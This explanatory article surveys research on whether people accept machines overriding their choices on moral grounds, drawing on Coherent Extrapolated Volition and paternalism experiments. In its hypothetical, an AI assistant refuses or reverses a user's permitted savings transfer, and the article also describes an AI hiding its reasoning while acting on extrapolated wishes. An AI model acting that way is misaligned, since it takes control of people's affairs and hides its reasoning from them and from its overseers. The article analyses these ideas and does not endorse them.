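# Public attitudes toward machines overriding people's stated choices on moral grounds

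## What is a moral override by a machine, and what would public acceptance of it be?

An *override* is any action that blocks, replaces or reverses a person's *stated choice*, meaning what they say or select now, whatever the reason. A moral override by a machine is one that software or a robot carries out on moral grounds. For instance, a betting site may lock out a customer who seems unable to stop, or a chatbot may decline to write a threatening letter.

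Overrides are much older than computers. Governments make motorcyclists wear helmets, and doctors have kept bad news from patients. AI adds the prospect of a machine that predicts what a person would want after more thought and acts on the prediction. Some writers on AI have proposed building systems to do this. The systems would serve *idealized values*, the values a person or group would hold under better conditions, such as more knowledge and longer reflection. Whether the public would tolerate this is a question of fact, and people's answers are likely to depend on what the machine does and why.

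### Acting on what people would want

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay for the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would have asked for B had he known. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humankind. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would consider how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60%. It would also need far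 more agreement to steer people toward something than to stop something they would regret, although Yudkowsky made this rule optional later in the essay. He meant the whole scheme as a starting point, which could be replaced by a vote based on humanity's extrapolated wishes.

This idea covers two kinds of correction. In the first, Fred is wrong about a fact, and almost anyone would hand him box B. In the second, Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who has decided to kill a man named Steve out of hatred, but who would be horrified at the wish if the hatred faded. Here the AI corrects what Fred wants, and it needs a theory of which parts of Fred count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry makes nearly the same distinction. A "weak" paternalist interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, while a "strong" paternalist also interferes with ends that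 seem mistaken or irrational.

The second correction may not have a single right answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that an idealized self can serve as an authoritative standard of value, partly because the standard may be indeterminate. A person may end up with different values after a month of reflection among cautious friends than after one among gamblers. If so, any machine said to act on idealized values relies on a prior choice about which kind of reflection counts.

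### A ladder of responses

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant with access to her bank account to bet all $60,000 of her savings on one high-risk cryptocurrency. The assistant predicts, from her past decisions, that she would reject the idea after a week's thought. It could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | What becomes of her stated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows her how often such bets lose most of the money, then asks whether to go ahead | It stands |
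| Recommend | Advises against the bet and suggests risking $3,000 instead | It stands |
| Set a default | Fills in $3,000 on the order, which she can change back with one tap | It stands only if she restores it |
| Refuse | Declines to place the bet and leaves the money where it is | Blocked here, perhaps open elsewhere |
| Act against the instruction | Moves the money into a one-year bond that she cannot cash early | Replaced |

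Informing and recommending are *soft interventions* because they influence the woman but leave the choice open. Locking the money in a bond is a *hard intervention* because the assistant decides in her place. Defaults and refusals fall in between and are harder to classify. Defaults usually count as soft, but the standard examples, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, reach people before they have chosen anything. This woman has already chosen, so a default that swaps in a smaller sum overrides her until she notices it. If she can place the bet herself in five minutes, an assistant that refuses has merely declined to help, but if it controls the only route to her money, refusing comes close to removing the option.

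Public health officials have used a similar ladder for years. The version in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethics tools for decision makers* runs from doing nothing to removing choice altogether, for example by making masks compulsory. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) argues that the Nuffield ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, when some interventions increase it. This objection applies to the savings case too, because a woman who learns the true odds arguably has more control over her money than before. So someone who welcomes the assistant's warning need not be giving up freedom in exchange for safety, and the common preference for informing over restricting does not by itself show how much freedom people would give up.

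One of the ways Yudkowsky lists to help Fred, quietly moving the diamond from box B to box A, doesn't fit on this ladder. Fred then gets both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted. This is rarely possible in real cases. For example, an assistant can't turn a bad bet into a good one.

### Three grounds for an override

So far, the assistant's only reason to interfere has been the woman's own good. This is paternalism in the strict sense, which means interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes it will benefit them. When software interferes this way, it is usually called algorithmic or technology paternalism. Rochi, Rauschnabel and colleagues (2024), in *Technology paternalism*, include the claim to serve the user's welfare in their definition. They argue that without this claim, people experience the same restriction as simply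 a loss of control.

If half of the $60,000 belongs to her husband, who knows nothing of the plan, the assistant can refuse on a different ground, preventing harm to someone else. In another version, the money is all hers, she can easily afford to lose it, and the bet is on the date of a celebrity's death. An assistant that refuses this bet as distasteful acts on a moral principle. Philosophers call the legal version legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid some conduct simply because it is wrong. The encyclopedia's example is dwarf tossing, which a legislature might ban even though the dwarfs agree to it, earn money from it and wear helmets.

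Attitudes are likely to differ across these cases. The woman can waive protection of her own interests but not of her husband's. Survey respondents may also identify with different people in each case. In the first, they probably imagine an assistant blocking their own transfer, while in the second, some will imagine being the husband. In the third, nobody obviously benefits from the refusal, so support presumably depends on whether people share the principle behind it. A finding that people approve of a machine protecting third parties is therefore weak evidence that they would let it protect them from their own choices.

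Actual policies often mix the grounds. A designer might defend a block on large bets as protection for both the customer and the customer's children. Unless researchers state the reason and vary it, they cannot tell which reason people are responding to.

In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) distinguish "implicit" moral machines, whose errors can hurt people, from "explicit" ones, which have to resolve moral dilemmas. A skin cancer detector that can miss a tumour is implicit, while the savings assistant is explicit because it has to weigh the woman's say over her money against her welfare. Much of what psychologists know about anger at machines concerns errors, but an assistant that refuses the bet may be working as its designers intended.

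### What acceptance could mean

If the assistant refuses, one question is whether the woman believes it had the right to decide. This is *perceived legitimacy*, which is different from whether the assistant really had that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) entry credits the sociologist Max Weber with the influential account of perceived legitimacy, in which a regime is legitimate when its subjects hold certain beliefs about it. Surveys can measure such beliefs.

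They cannot settle who has the right to decide, and philosophers disagree about what would. For Joseph Raz, an authority is normally justified if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying its directives than by judging for themselves. In the savings case, that test favours any assistant that manages money more wisely than its owner, even if every customer resents it. John Locke's account starts from consent, and the woman never agreed to let software veto her investments. Yudkowsky denies that coherent extrapolated volition would have any moral authority and sees no duty to agree with it, yet it would have enormous power. When a questioner in the essay worries that it could coerce people, his main safeguard is a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and stop the AI before it starts, but this does not involve asking the public.

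Perceived legitimacy also differs from approval (liking a decision or its result), use (keeping the product), compliance (doing what the machine requires) and protest (complaints, campaigns and angry departures), which are all easier to observe. One person's responses can conflict. If the cryptocurrency collapses a month later, the woman may be relieved, still think the assistant had no right to refuse, and keep using it because her bank offers nothing else. A company that measured satisfaction by counting active users would count her as satisfied.

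### Reactance

Even a helpful override can make people angry. Psychologists explain much of this anger by *reactance*, the urge to resist and to restore a freedom that one feels has been taken away. Jack Brehm introduced the theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in four steps. A person believes they are free to do something, something threatens or eliminates that freedom, reactance rises, and the person tries to get the freedom back. The last step can be direct, as when the person does the forbidden thing. For example, underage college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. It can also be indirect, as when people attack whoever imposed the restriction or come to want the forbidden option more.

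On this theory, the top of the ladder should provoke the most resistance, because it eliminates a freedom, while advice only threatens one. But the lower rungs can provoke resistance too. *Beyond Standard Defaults* describes how shoppers may become sceptical and resist if they think a seller preselected a green product for profit rather than out of concern for the environment. In the savings case, the woman's reaction could depend heavily on whether she thinks her bank earns more when her money stays put.

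Explaining a restriction may do little to reduce people's resistance to it. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, had 57 students imagine phoning a landlord about a flat. In one group, he refused to rent to students and hung up. In another, he apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused him trouble. A control group got the flat. On a five-point scale of reactance, the two refused groups averaged 3.84 and 3.78, against 2.19 for the control group. The explanation did seem to delay the physical reaction, since heart rates rose immediately after the curt refusal but only later after the explained one. With about 19 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from explaining, and the landlord was a human protecting his own interests. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that telling people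 an override is for their own good will calm them.

People feel reactance only about freedoms they know they have, as Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. An AI assistant that never displayed the risky bet would provoke nobody, at least until someone found out. Rosenberg and colleagues note that when people try to regain a freedom and fail, reactance can give way to a sense of defeat. Users who do not object may therefore agree with the override, may not have noticed it, or may have given up.

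### What different studies can show

Much of the evidence, including the landlord experiment, comes from *vignettes*, short stories that participants read and rate. Their main strength is that a researcher can change a single detail, such as whether a person or a program refuses, and attribute any difference in the ratings to it. But participants only imagine the refusal, and people are not always good at predicting how they would react.

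*Experiments with real stakes* partly fix this. Participants might earn money in a task and then watch a program override one of their decisions, so that resisting costs them money. The sums are small, however, and no ethics board would let a researcher freeze someone's savings. People asked about one feature at a time also tend to want all of them. *Choice experiments* address this by having participants choose repeatedly between packages, such as a cheap assistant that sometimes refuses and a more expensive one that always obeys. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how much people would pay to avoid refusals. The estimates cover only the features on offer, and participants usually don't have to pay for what they choose.

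Unlike small experiments, polls can show how common an opinion is in a whole country, but they are a poor guide to what people would think with better information. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative survey in which the median American driver claimed to be among the safest quarter of drivers. People who start from that belief will expect a self-driving car to be very safe.

Records of cancellations, complaints and switched-off features show what people did when a real product blocked what they wanted to do. They rarely include a comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether a refusal affected a customer's decision. The customer may have left because of the price, or stayed because there was no alternative.

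### Visible overrides and endorsed ones

A defender of idealized values could fairly object to most of these studies. Participants see an override, in which a person wanted one thing and a machine did another. The defender claims that the machine gives people what they would endorse after learning more and thinking longer, but a participant who spends two minutes on a vignette has not done that learning or thinking. Even if the researcher states in the vignette that the assistant predicted correctly, the participant may not believe it.

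How widely the objection applies depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance. At short distance, people would readily agree once they heard the explanation, which a researcher can test by explaining and then asking. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, so testing for agreement would take a much longer study. At long distance, they would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. No experiment could show that present-day people endorse something they cannot understand, so their acceptance would have to rest on trust in the process.

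Yudkowsky wrote that a human friend should not extrapolate your wishes beyond the point where you would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of meddling in each other's lives. He did not hold a powerful AI to the same rule. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer. He also guessed that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would do harm by arguing with people or even by displaying its reasoning. If the AI therefore kept its reasoning hidden, people would see only the effects of its overrides and have no explanation to accept or reject.

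## When do people let one person override another's choice?

Someone who resents a machine for blocking a bet might resent a bank clerk just as much for doing the same. Researchers need to know how people treat overrides by humans before they can tell whether people object to the machine or to the override. Economists have studied this by giving one participant the power to limit another's choices, usually with real money at stake.

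### Informing and restricting

In the largest of these experiments, *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 14,000 Americans as "spectators". Each spectator decided whether to interfere in another person's choice between a safe $4 and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. This person, the "stakeholder", wanted the gamble because they had the odds wrong, and would have taken the $4 if they had known the right odds. The researchers truthfully told the spectator all of this. They had asked people on an online labour platform which option they preferred under a clear description of the odds and under an unclear one, and used only those who chose the $4 when the description was clear and the gamble when it was unclear.

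The first study randomly gave each of its 8,004 spectators one of two powers. Some could make a soft intervention, telling the stakeholder the true odds and letting them choose. Others could make a hard intervention, giving the stakeholder the $4 and removing the choice. Some stakeholders were mistaken because they had miscalculated, others because they had received wrong information. Each spectator made one decision, and the researchers carried out one in five of these decisions.

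Informing the stakeholder and restricting their choice should lead to the same result, because a stakeholder who knows the odds picks the $4. But spectators were much more willing to inform than to restrict, so they cared about more than the result. When the stakeholder had miscalculated, 85.9% of spectators who could inform did so, but only 33.5% of those who could restrict did. When the stakeholder had received wrong information, the figures were 87.5% and 30.0%, so it hardly mattered whose fault the mistake was. Republicans and other Americans also made almost the same decisions, which led Bartling and colleagues to suggest that political disputes over paternalism may be mostly about whether policies work.

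Spectators with the hard power could not send information instead. If they did not intervene, the stakeholder went ahead with a misunderstood gamble. About two-thirds of these spectators let that happen, so they can't have been waiting for a gentler remedy.

This experiment is about as close as any with humans has come to acting on what someone would choose if better informed. Outside the laboratory, anyone who overrides a choice for the chooser's own good has to guess what that person would want, and critics can say the guess is wrong, but the spectators in this experiment knew. In terms of Yudkowsky's example, most would tell Fred where the diamond was, but only a third would override his choice and give him box B.

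The experiment covers only mistakes about facts. The stakes were also small, and people might be more willing to restrict someone's choice to save that person's house than to save them $4. The stakeholders were included only to make the decisions real, so the study does not show how people feel when someone else restricts their choices.

### Two reasons for holding back

The gamble pays $5 on average, more than the safe $4, so some spectators may have left it in place because they thought it was the better deal, rather than out of respect for the stakeholder's freedom. A second study, with 6,033 new spectators, separated these reasons by adding a group who had to assign either the $4 or the gamble, without the option of letting the stakeholder choose. In this group, 69.8% assigned the $4. In the other two groups, results were much as before: 82.5% of one informed the stakeholder, and 35.4%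 of the other restricted the choice. So roughly twice as many people thought the $4 was better for the stakeholder as were willing to impose it.

Bartling and colleagues use these gaps to estimate how common two outlooks are. *Welfarists* judge an intervention only by whether it leaves the person better off. *Libertarian paternalists* also want to make people better off, by those people's own standards, but never by reducing their freedom to choose. The researchers assume that spectators always intervene when doing so improves welfare without reducing freedom, and never intervene when it lowers welfare without increasing freedom.

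| Type of spectator | Informs? | Restricts? | How the share is estimated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarist who thinks the $4 is better | Yes | Yes | Those who restricted | 35.4% |
| Libertarian paternalist | Yes | No | Those who assigned the $4, minus those who restricted | 34.4% |
| Welfarist who thinks the gamble is better | No | No | Those who did not inform | 17.5% |
| Neither: prefers the gamble for the stakeholder but values an informed choice more | Yes | No | Those who informed, minus those who assigned the $4 | 12.7% |

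These are population shares, calculated by subtracting one group's behaviour from another's. No spectator made all three decisions, so no individual could be identified as a libertarian paternalist.

The estimates give a rough idea of how much acceptance of overrides could rise if predictions improved. If everyone came to believe that the $4 was better for the stakeholder, all the welfarists would restrict. Support for restricting would then rise from 35% to about 53%, or to 66% if everyone in the table's last row joined them. The libertarian paternalists would still refuse to restrict, because they already agree that the $4 is better. They are only about a third of the population, but they help form both the majority in favour of informing and the majority against restricting.

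The spectators' behaviour also partly matched their political views. Forty-seven percent disagreed that the government can sometimes improve citizens' well-being by restricting their freedom of choice, and those who had declined to restrict the stakeholder were more likely to disagree.

### What the chooser knows, and how long they have thought

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. This justification does not apply if the man knows about the danger.

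People seem less willing to override a choice when the chooser is better informed. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), participants made rules for someone choosing between a sure payment and a lottery. They could leave the choice alone or impose one of the options. In the first experiment, 300 rule-makers knew the lottery's exact odds, while the chooser either knew them too or had seen between 0 and 1,000 sample draws. Rule-makers intervened less often as the chooser's knowledge grew. In the second experiment, with 600 rule-makers, 22% imposed an option when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8% when the chooser knew them exactly.

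Rule-makers in the second experiment could decide whether to tell another chooser the odds. About 80% did, and the share was the same whether or not they could also impose an option. But 24% of those who withheld the odds then imposed an option, compared with 6% of those who shared them. Grossmann estimates that about 3% of people withhold information in order to intervene. This small minority would matter if it ran a service that controlled both what its users know and what they can choose.

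Surprisingly, 31% of rule-makers intervened when the chooser had a 50% chance of knowing the odds, more than when the chooser certainly did not know them. Grossmann has no explanation for this. The case deserves more study because anyone who writes one rule for a large population is dealing with a mix of informed and uninformed people.

People who respect informed choices might also respect considered ones. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) tested this with 2,702 American adults, who made rules for a player facing 25 boxes. The player earned $20 for each box opened, but one box, chosen at random, wiped out all the winnings if opened. Participants could limit how many boxes the player opened. Each participant made rules for one of three kinds of player: one who decided on the spot, one who had a day to think, or one who decided on the spot but could revise the decision a day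 later.

Giving players time to think did not change the caps that rule-makers set. The caps averaged 17.4 boxes for players who decided on the spot and 17.7 for players who waited a day, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small effect. Rule-makers set similar caps even though they expected the average player to open about 12 boxes on the spot but 11 after a day, which most of them would have considered an improvement.

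A fourth group of rule-makers could impose the one-day wait themselves, on top of any cap. About 39% did so, and their caps were no looser than anyone else's, which suggests that they did not see waiting as a gentler substitute for a cap. Adding this option raised the share who restricted the player in some way from 68% to 78%. Grossmann suggests that people aim waiting periods at slightly reckless players and caps at extreme ones, although the experiment did not test this directly.

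About two-thirds of these rule-makers set a cap, twice the share who restricted the stakeholder in *Free to Fail?*. Caps may have been more common because they took away less choice. The average rule-maker thought the player should open about 10 boxes but allowed 17 or 18. Average winnings peak at 12 or 13 boxes, so a typical cap blocked only choices that were likely to leave the player worse off. In *Free to Fail?*, spectators could restrict the stakeholder only by removing the choice entirely. People may therefore accept a machine that blocks extreme choices far more readily than one that picks the best option for them. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and being asked for a maximum may itself encourage people to set one.

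Thinking about boxes for a day is also a poor proxy for reflecting on one's values. Grossmann accepts that the result may not hold for emotional decisions such as buying a gun, for which several US states require a waiting period.

### Whose idea of "better"?

In *Free to Fail?*, the stakeholder's own informed preference determined which option was better, but the person intervening usually has to judge that too. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied such judgments in *What Motivates Paternalism?*. Participants decided which of three payment plans to make available to another person. The plans differed in how much they paid the same day and how much they paid six months later, and those that paid more early paid less overall. When one plan paid nothing now and 15 later, 15% of participants withheld a plan that paid 2 now and 9 later, and 31% withheld one that paid 4 now and 2 later.

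Participants restricted the chooser's options even though they could advise against a plan with a message or a red asterisk. On the whole, they believed that their restrictions helped the chooser. A common argument for such restrictions is that money available today tempts people into choices they regret. When the researchers removed that temptation by pushing all the payments into the future, participants imposed slightly more patience, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience itself.

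Participants who chose patiently for themselves also demanded more patience from others. This result clearly favoured the idea that people impose their own ideals. If people were instead trying to protect others from a weakness they shared, those who struggled to save would have been the strictest. The same pattern appeared in participants' political views. Lighter drinkers were keener on raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction, where they would not have to pay them.

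Participants also overestimated how closely other people's choices resembled their own. Patient participants set stricter limits than impatient ones, yet they did not expect to block more people. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were misguided even when judged by the participants' own aims.

People took some account of what the chooser wanted. They imposed much more patience on choosers who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content to be impatient. So people seem more willing to restrict someone who wants to be different.

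One might hope that an intervener who knew exactly what the chooser would want would set their own tastes aside. Grossmann tested this in the second of the lottery experiments, by telling rule-makers which option an uninformed chooser would have picked with full information. In Grossmann's model, a rule-maker values an option *z* as

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z)

where U is the rule-maker's own liking for the option, V is the chooser's, and φ is the weight the rule-maker puts on their own taste. Mill's view implies that φ should be zero. For rule-makers who imposed an option while knowing the chooser's informed preference, the estimate was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. In other words, they gave their own taste nearly as much weight as the chooser's.

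Interveners also leaned towards safety. When rule-maker and chooser both preferred the sure payment, interveners imposed it 80% of the time. When both preferred the lottery, interveners imposed the lottery only 52% of the time, so nearly half of them forced the chooser to take an option that neither person preferred. Grossmann speculates that people fear feeling responsible if the lottery pays nothing.

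These findings complicate the job of defining the "better" values that a machine should serve. Participants mostly thought they were helping, and they overestimated how much others agreed with them. Designers may make the same mistake if they judge a system by whether its idea of what a user would want on reflection looks sensible. They could then approve a system that shares their own ideals and is a little too cautious. If Carlsmith is right that idealized values may be indeterminate, there may be no fact about the user clear enough to correct the designers. The lottery experiment suggests that even a clear fact corrects people only halfway.

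### Wanting guidance

People may still want advice when a decision is hard. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,867 participants, comparing advisers who recommended an option with advisers who left a difficult decision entirely to the client. People judged the advisers who made no recommendation to be less competent and less helpful. They were also less likely to return to these advisers or recommend them, and they paid them less. The advisers did not expect these reactions.

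People valued a recommendation even when they had not requested one. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, describes an experiment in which patients either asked the doctor what to do or did not. In both cases, people preferred the doctor who gave advice. Medical Xpress (2020) reports similar results for hypothetical investments and for a boss's feedback on a presentation. In the final experiment, participants did not get angry at advisers even when the outcome was bad.

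The researchers call this a preference for paternalism, but the "paternalistic" doctor in these experiments only gives advice, so the finding need not contradict *Free to Fail?*. A patient who hears "I would have the operation" can still say no, just as a person can ignore the assistant that suggests a smaller bet. The same patient could want that advice and still be furious if the surgeon operated without consent. An adviser who offers no opinion fails to provide the expertise the client came for, whereas someone who restricts a choice takes away something the client already had. Since the experiments compared advice with no advice, they can't show how clients would react to an adviser who decided for them.

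Two small interview studies of patients suggest that people delegate technical questions more easily than questions about how to live, which are mostly what idealized values concern. In *Cultural Differences in Patients' Preferences for Paternalism*, 12 White American respondents, 60% of that group, said they preferred autonomy. They respected their doctors' expertise but considered themselves the experts on their own bodies, so they wanted the final say. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health-care decision making*, some people with Parkinson's disease were content to let the doctor set the dose of a drug, but patients wanted a bigger role when a treatment could seriously affect their quality of life. Some also trusted a doctor with a decision only after knowing them for a while.

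An adviser can give an opinion and still leave the decision to the other person. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* offers a script for doctors whose patients smoke. The doctor says that quitting is important for the patient's health, acknowledges that it is hard, and adds that the choice is wholly the patient's. Kassirer's results suggest that a doctor who gave no opinion would seem less competent. The theory behind the script predicts that patients may hear the opinion as an order if the doctor doesn't also acknowledge the difficulty and say that the choice is theirs. People may not want such advice from machines, since there is evidence that they want recommendations from human experts but only information from AI.

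### Resistance to soft interventions

Advice and information are popular partly because people can easily notice them. Governments also use many soft interventions that are less visible, such as healthier or thriftier defaults, and call them *nudges*. Bartling and colleagues cite several surveys, including Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber's *A worldwide consensus on nudging? Not quite, but almost* (2018), in which majorities in various countries approved of a wide range of soft interventions.

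However, Arad and Rubinstein found in *The people's perspective on libertarian-paternalistic policies* (2018) that some people opposed even soft interventions by the government. Bartling and colleagues list this study among several in which people resisted interventions they considered manipulative. A default might seem manipulative when a warning does not, because a warning gives a reason that people can weigh and reject, while a default can work on people who never notice it. The freedom to change the default may be worth little to those people. Someone could therefore resent the method even if they share the government's goal and know that every option is still open.

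For such people, an intervention must do more than leave the choice open. They would presumably prefer a savings assistant that states the odds to one that quietly fills in $3,000. They would also have reason to object to an AI that hid its reasoning, even if it removed no options.

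## Do people object to machines making moral decisions?

Most spectators in *Free to Fail?* would not take a choice away from someone who had misunderstood the odds. People would therefore probably object to a machine that takes choices away, even if they have nothing against machines. They may also object more strongly because it is a machine.

Much of the debate over that penalty starts from Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), which reports nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read a scenario in which either a machine or a person made a decision affecting someone's life or liberty. They then rated statements that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding. The researchers reversed the last rating and averaged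 all three into a score from 1 to 5. Because the statements are about who may decide, the score is closer to a measure of perceived legitimacy than of approval of the result.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

The first study was about who should make life-and-death decisions on the road, a human driver or the computer program in a self-driving car. The second compared a parole committee with a supercomputer called CompNet. In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military scenario, either a colonel or CompNet fires a missile at a terrorist hiding in a crowded suburb.

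| Scenario | People recruited | Machine's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 242 | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 241 | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Surgery, child dies | 240 | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 242 | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 485 | 1.90 | 3.53 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 239 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

The machine scored lower than the human every time, and always below the midpoint of 3. People might have scored it lower because they expected it to make worse decisions, so the later studies stated the outcome. In the larger drone study, half the participants read that the missile missed the terrorist and killed four children. The other half read that it killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. The better outcome raised the two decision-makers' combined average score from 2.37 to 3.08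 but did not significantly change the gap between them. HealthComp also scored lower than Dr. Jones when Jason recovered completely.

In these studies, participants learned that the machine's decision had turned out well and still thought the machine less entitled to decide than a human who had made the same decision. This casts doubt on the argument, which a defender of idealized values might make, that resentment will fade once people see that the machine was right.

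Some of the wording in the first surgery and drone studies favoured the humans. Participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" while the doctor or officer had plenty. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the drone study with 243 new people and without those lines. The scores barely changed, at 1.65 for CompNet and 2.77 for the colonel. The parole study had a different imbalance, as its committee consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, while CompNet was a general-purpose government computer.

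None of the scenarios is a moral override, because Jason's parents haven't refused the operation and the parole applicant has no right to leave. Experiments with robot nurses come closer. Participants were also lukewarm about a human doctor's right to decide. When Jason died, Dr. Jones scored only 2.81.

### Does the machine seem to have a mind?

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because they think a moral decision-maker needs a complete mind, which machines seem to lack. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, from *experience*, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. In the parole study, participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and the committee 3.88. The difference was much larger for experience, with CompNet at 1.20 and the committee at 3.70.

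The researchers then estimated how large the gap in permissibility would be if the machine and the human had the same mind ratings. In the parole study, it shrank from 1.6 points to about 0.6. In the larger drone study, it shrank from 1.6 to about 0.4, and in both surgery studies no significant gap remained. Agency helped explain the gap in all of these studies, and experience did so in all but the one with the successful operation. If that last result is reliable, a machine that seems to think well might gain some acceptance even if nobody believes it can feel.

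However, this kind of analysis cannot show whether participants' views of the decision-maker's mind shaped their judgments of permissibility or the reverse. Participants rated both in the same questionnaire, and someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may also rate its ability to think as low. The larger drone study offers weak evidence of this, because participants attributed more mind to the decision-maker when the strike went well. The success of a strike has no bearing on whether a colonel can feel pain, so approval probably influenced the mind ratings to some extent.

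A better test is to change how much mind a machine seems to have and see whether people find it more permissible for the machine to make moral decisions. In the eighth study, 240 participants heard HealthComp speak in either an expressionless computer voice that claimed no emotions or an expressive voice that claimed to have them. The expressive voice raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility was 2.29 with the flat voice and 2.43 with the emotional one, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional voice helped by making HealthComp seem to have more of a mind, but also unsettled people. The test was weak, though, because even the emotional HealthComp scored less than 2 for experience, while participants in the other surgery studies gave Dr. Jones about 4. How people would treat a machine they truly believed could feel is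 still unknown.

### Advice and expertise

People were more willing to let the machine, HealthComp, advise than decide. In the seventh study, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 wanted Dr. Jones to decide alone, and 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation.

Expertise had a large effect in one version of the ninth study and almost none in the other. In the first version, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose it. The second version recruited 482 people, and each participant rated just one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The higher success rate made no significant difference to the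 ratings. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, while Dr. Jones with a 75% rate scored 2.94, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Bigman and Gray conclude that superior expertise reduces objections to a machine only when a direct comparison makes that expertise hard to overlook. But participants in the two versions also answered different questions. Someone could pick HealthComp because it gives Jason the best chance and still think that computers should not make such decisions. On that reading, a machine's record of success makes people willing to use it but doesn't convince them that it has the right to decide.

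Knowing a decision-maker's track record may also reduce the aversion to machines. In the surgery scenario, Dr. Jones's rating was 0.90 points higher than HealthComp's when the child died and 0.72 points higher when the child recovered. In the second version of the ninth study, where participants knew the success rate of whichever decision-maker they rated, the gap was only 0.45. The scenarios differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the original aversion was doubt about the computer's competence.

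### Familiarity and the age of the evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated these nine studies with current AI. Participants in 2018 had to imagine an "autonomous statistics-based computer system" that delivered a verdict. Someone reading the same scenario today may picture a chatbot that can explain its decision and answer questions about it.

People seem to prefer machines for tasks they have already heard of machines doing. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) reports three surveys of about 100 people each, which asked whether computers or humans should make 18 kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing and the choice of advertisements. In the second survey, for 16 of the 18 decisions, people who knew more about computers making the decision were more likely to want computers to make it. In the third survey, the same link appeared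 for only 7 of the 18.

Familiarity might be a result of liking computers rather than a cause, so the researchers tried to create familiarity. They gave 177 people an article about kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but unsuitable donors swap donors with each other. Preferences about who should run an exchange then moved towards computers by about half a point on a five-point scale. Even an article with no information about how well computers do the job, or whether they already do it, had an effect. Being asked twice can't explain much of the shift, because participants also answered twice about five other decisions and those answers changed far less. A shift this large after one short article suggests that many people don't have firm views on unfamiliar cases.

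### Is there a default aversion?

When a machine decides for someone, that person usually loses control over the decision and may expect a worse result. They could be objecting to either of these rather than to the machine itself. Schaap and Bosse (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Beyond algorithm aversion*.

Their work builds on three experiments that the same research group published in 2023, with 1,192 people in Britain. Participants imagined that either an algorithm or a human expert was choosing investments or a date for them. The expected benefit was high or low, and the decision either took effect automatically or needed their permission. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they accepted the decision and the decision-maker. The experiments gave six comparisons between algorithm and human, and the human scored higher in two of them, by less than half a point.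 Giving participants the final say raised acceptance in all six, by between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

In the second investment experiment from 2023, participants with the final say accepted the algorithm almost as readily as the expert (5.23 versus 5.37). Among those without the final say, acceptance was 4.29 for the algorithm and 5.07 for the expert. This was the only significant result among 18 tests for such combined effects, so it may be a fluke. If it is real, people mind a machine mainly when they cannot stop it, as would be the case with an override.

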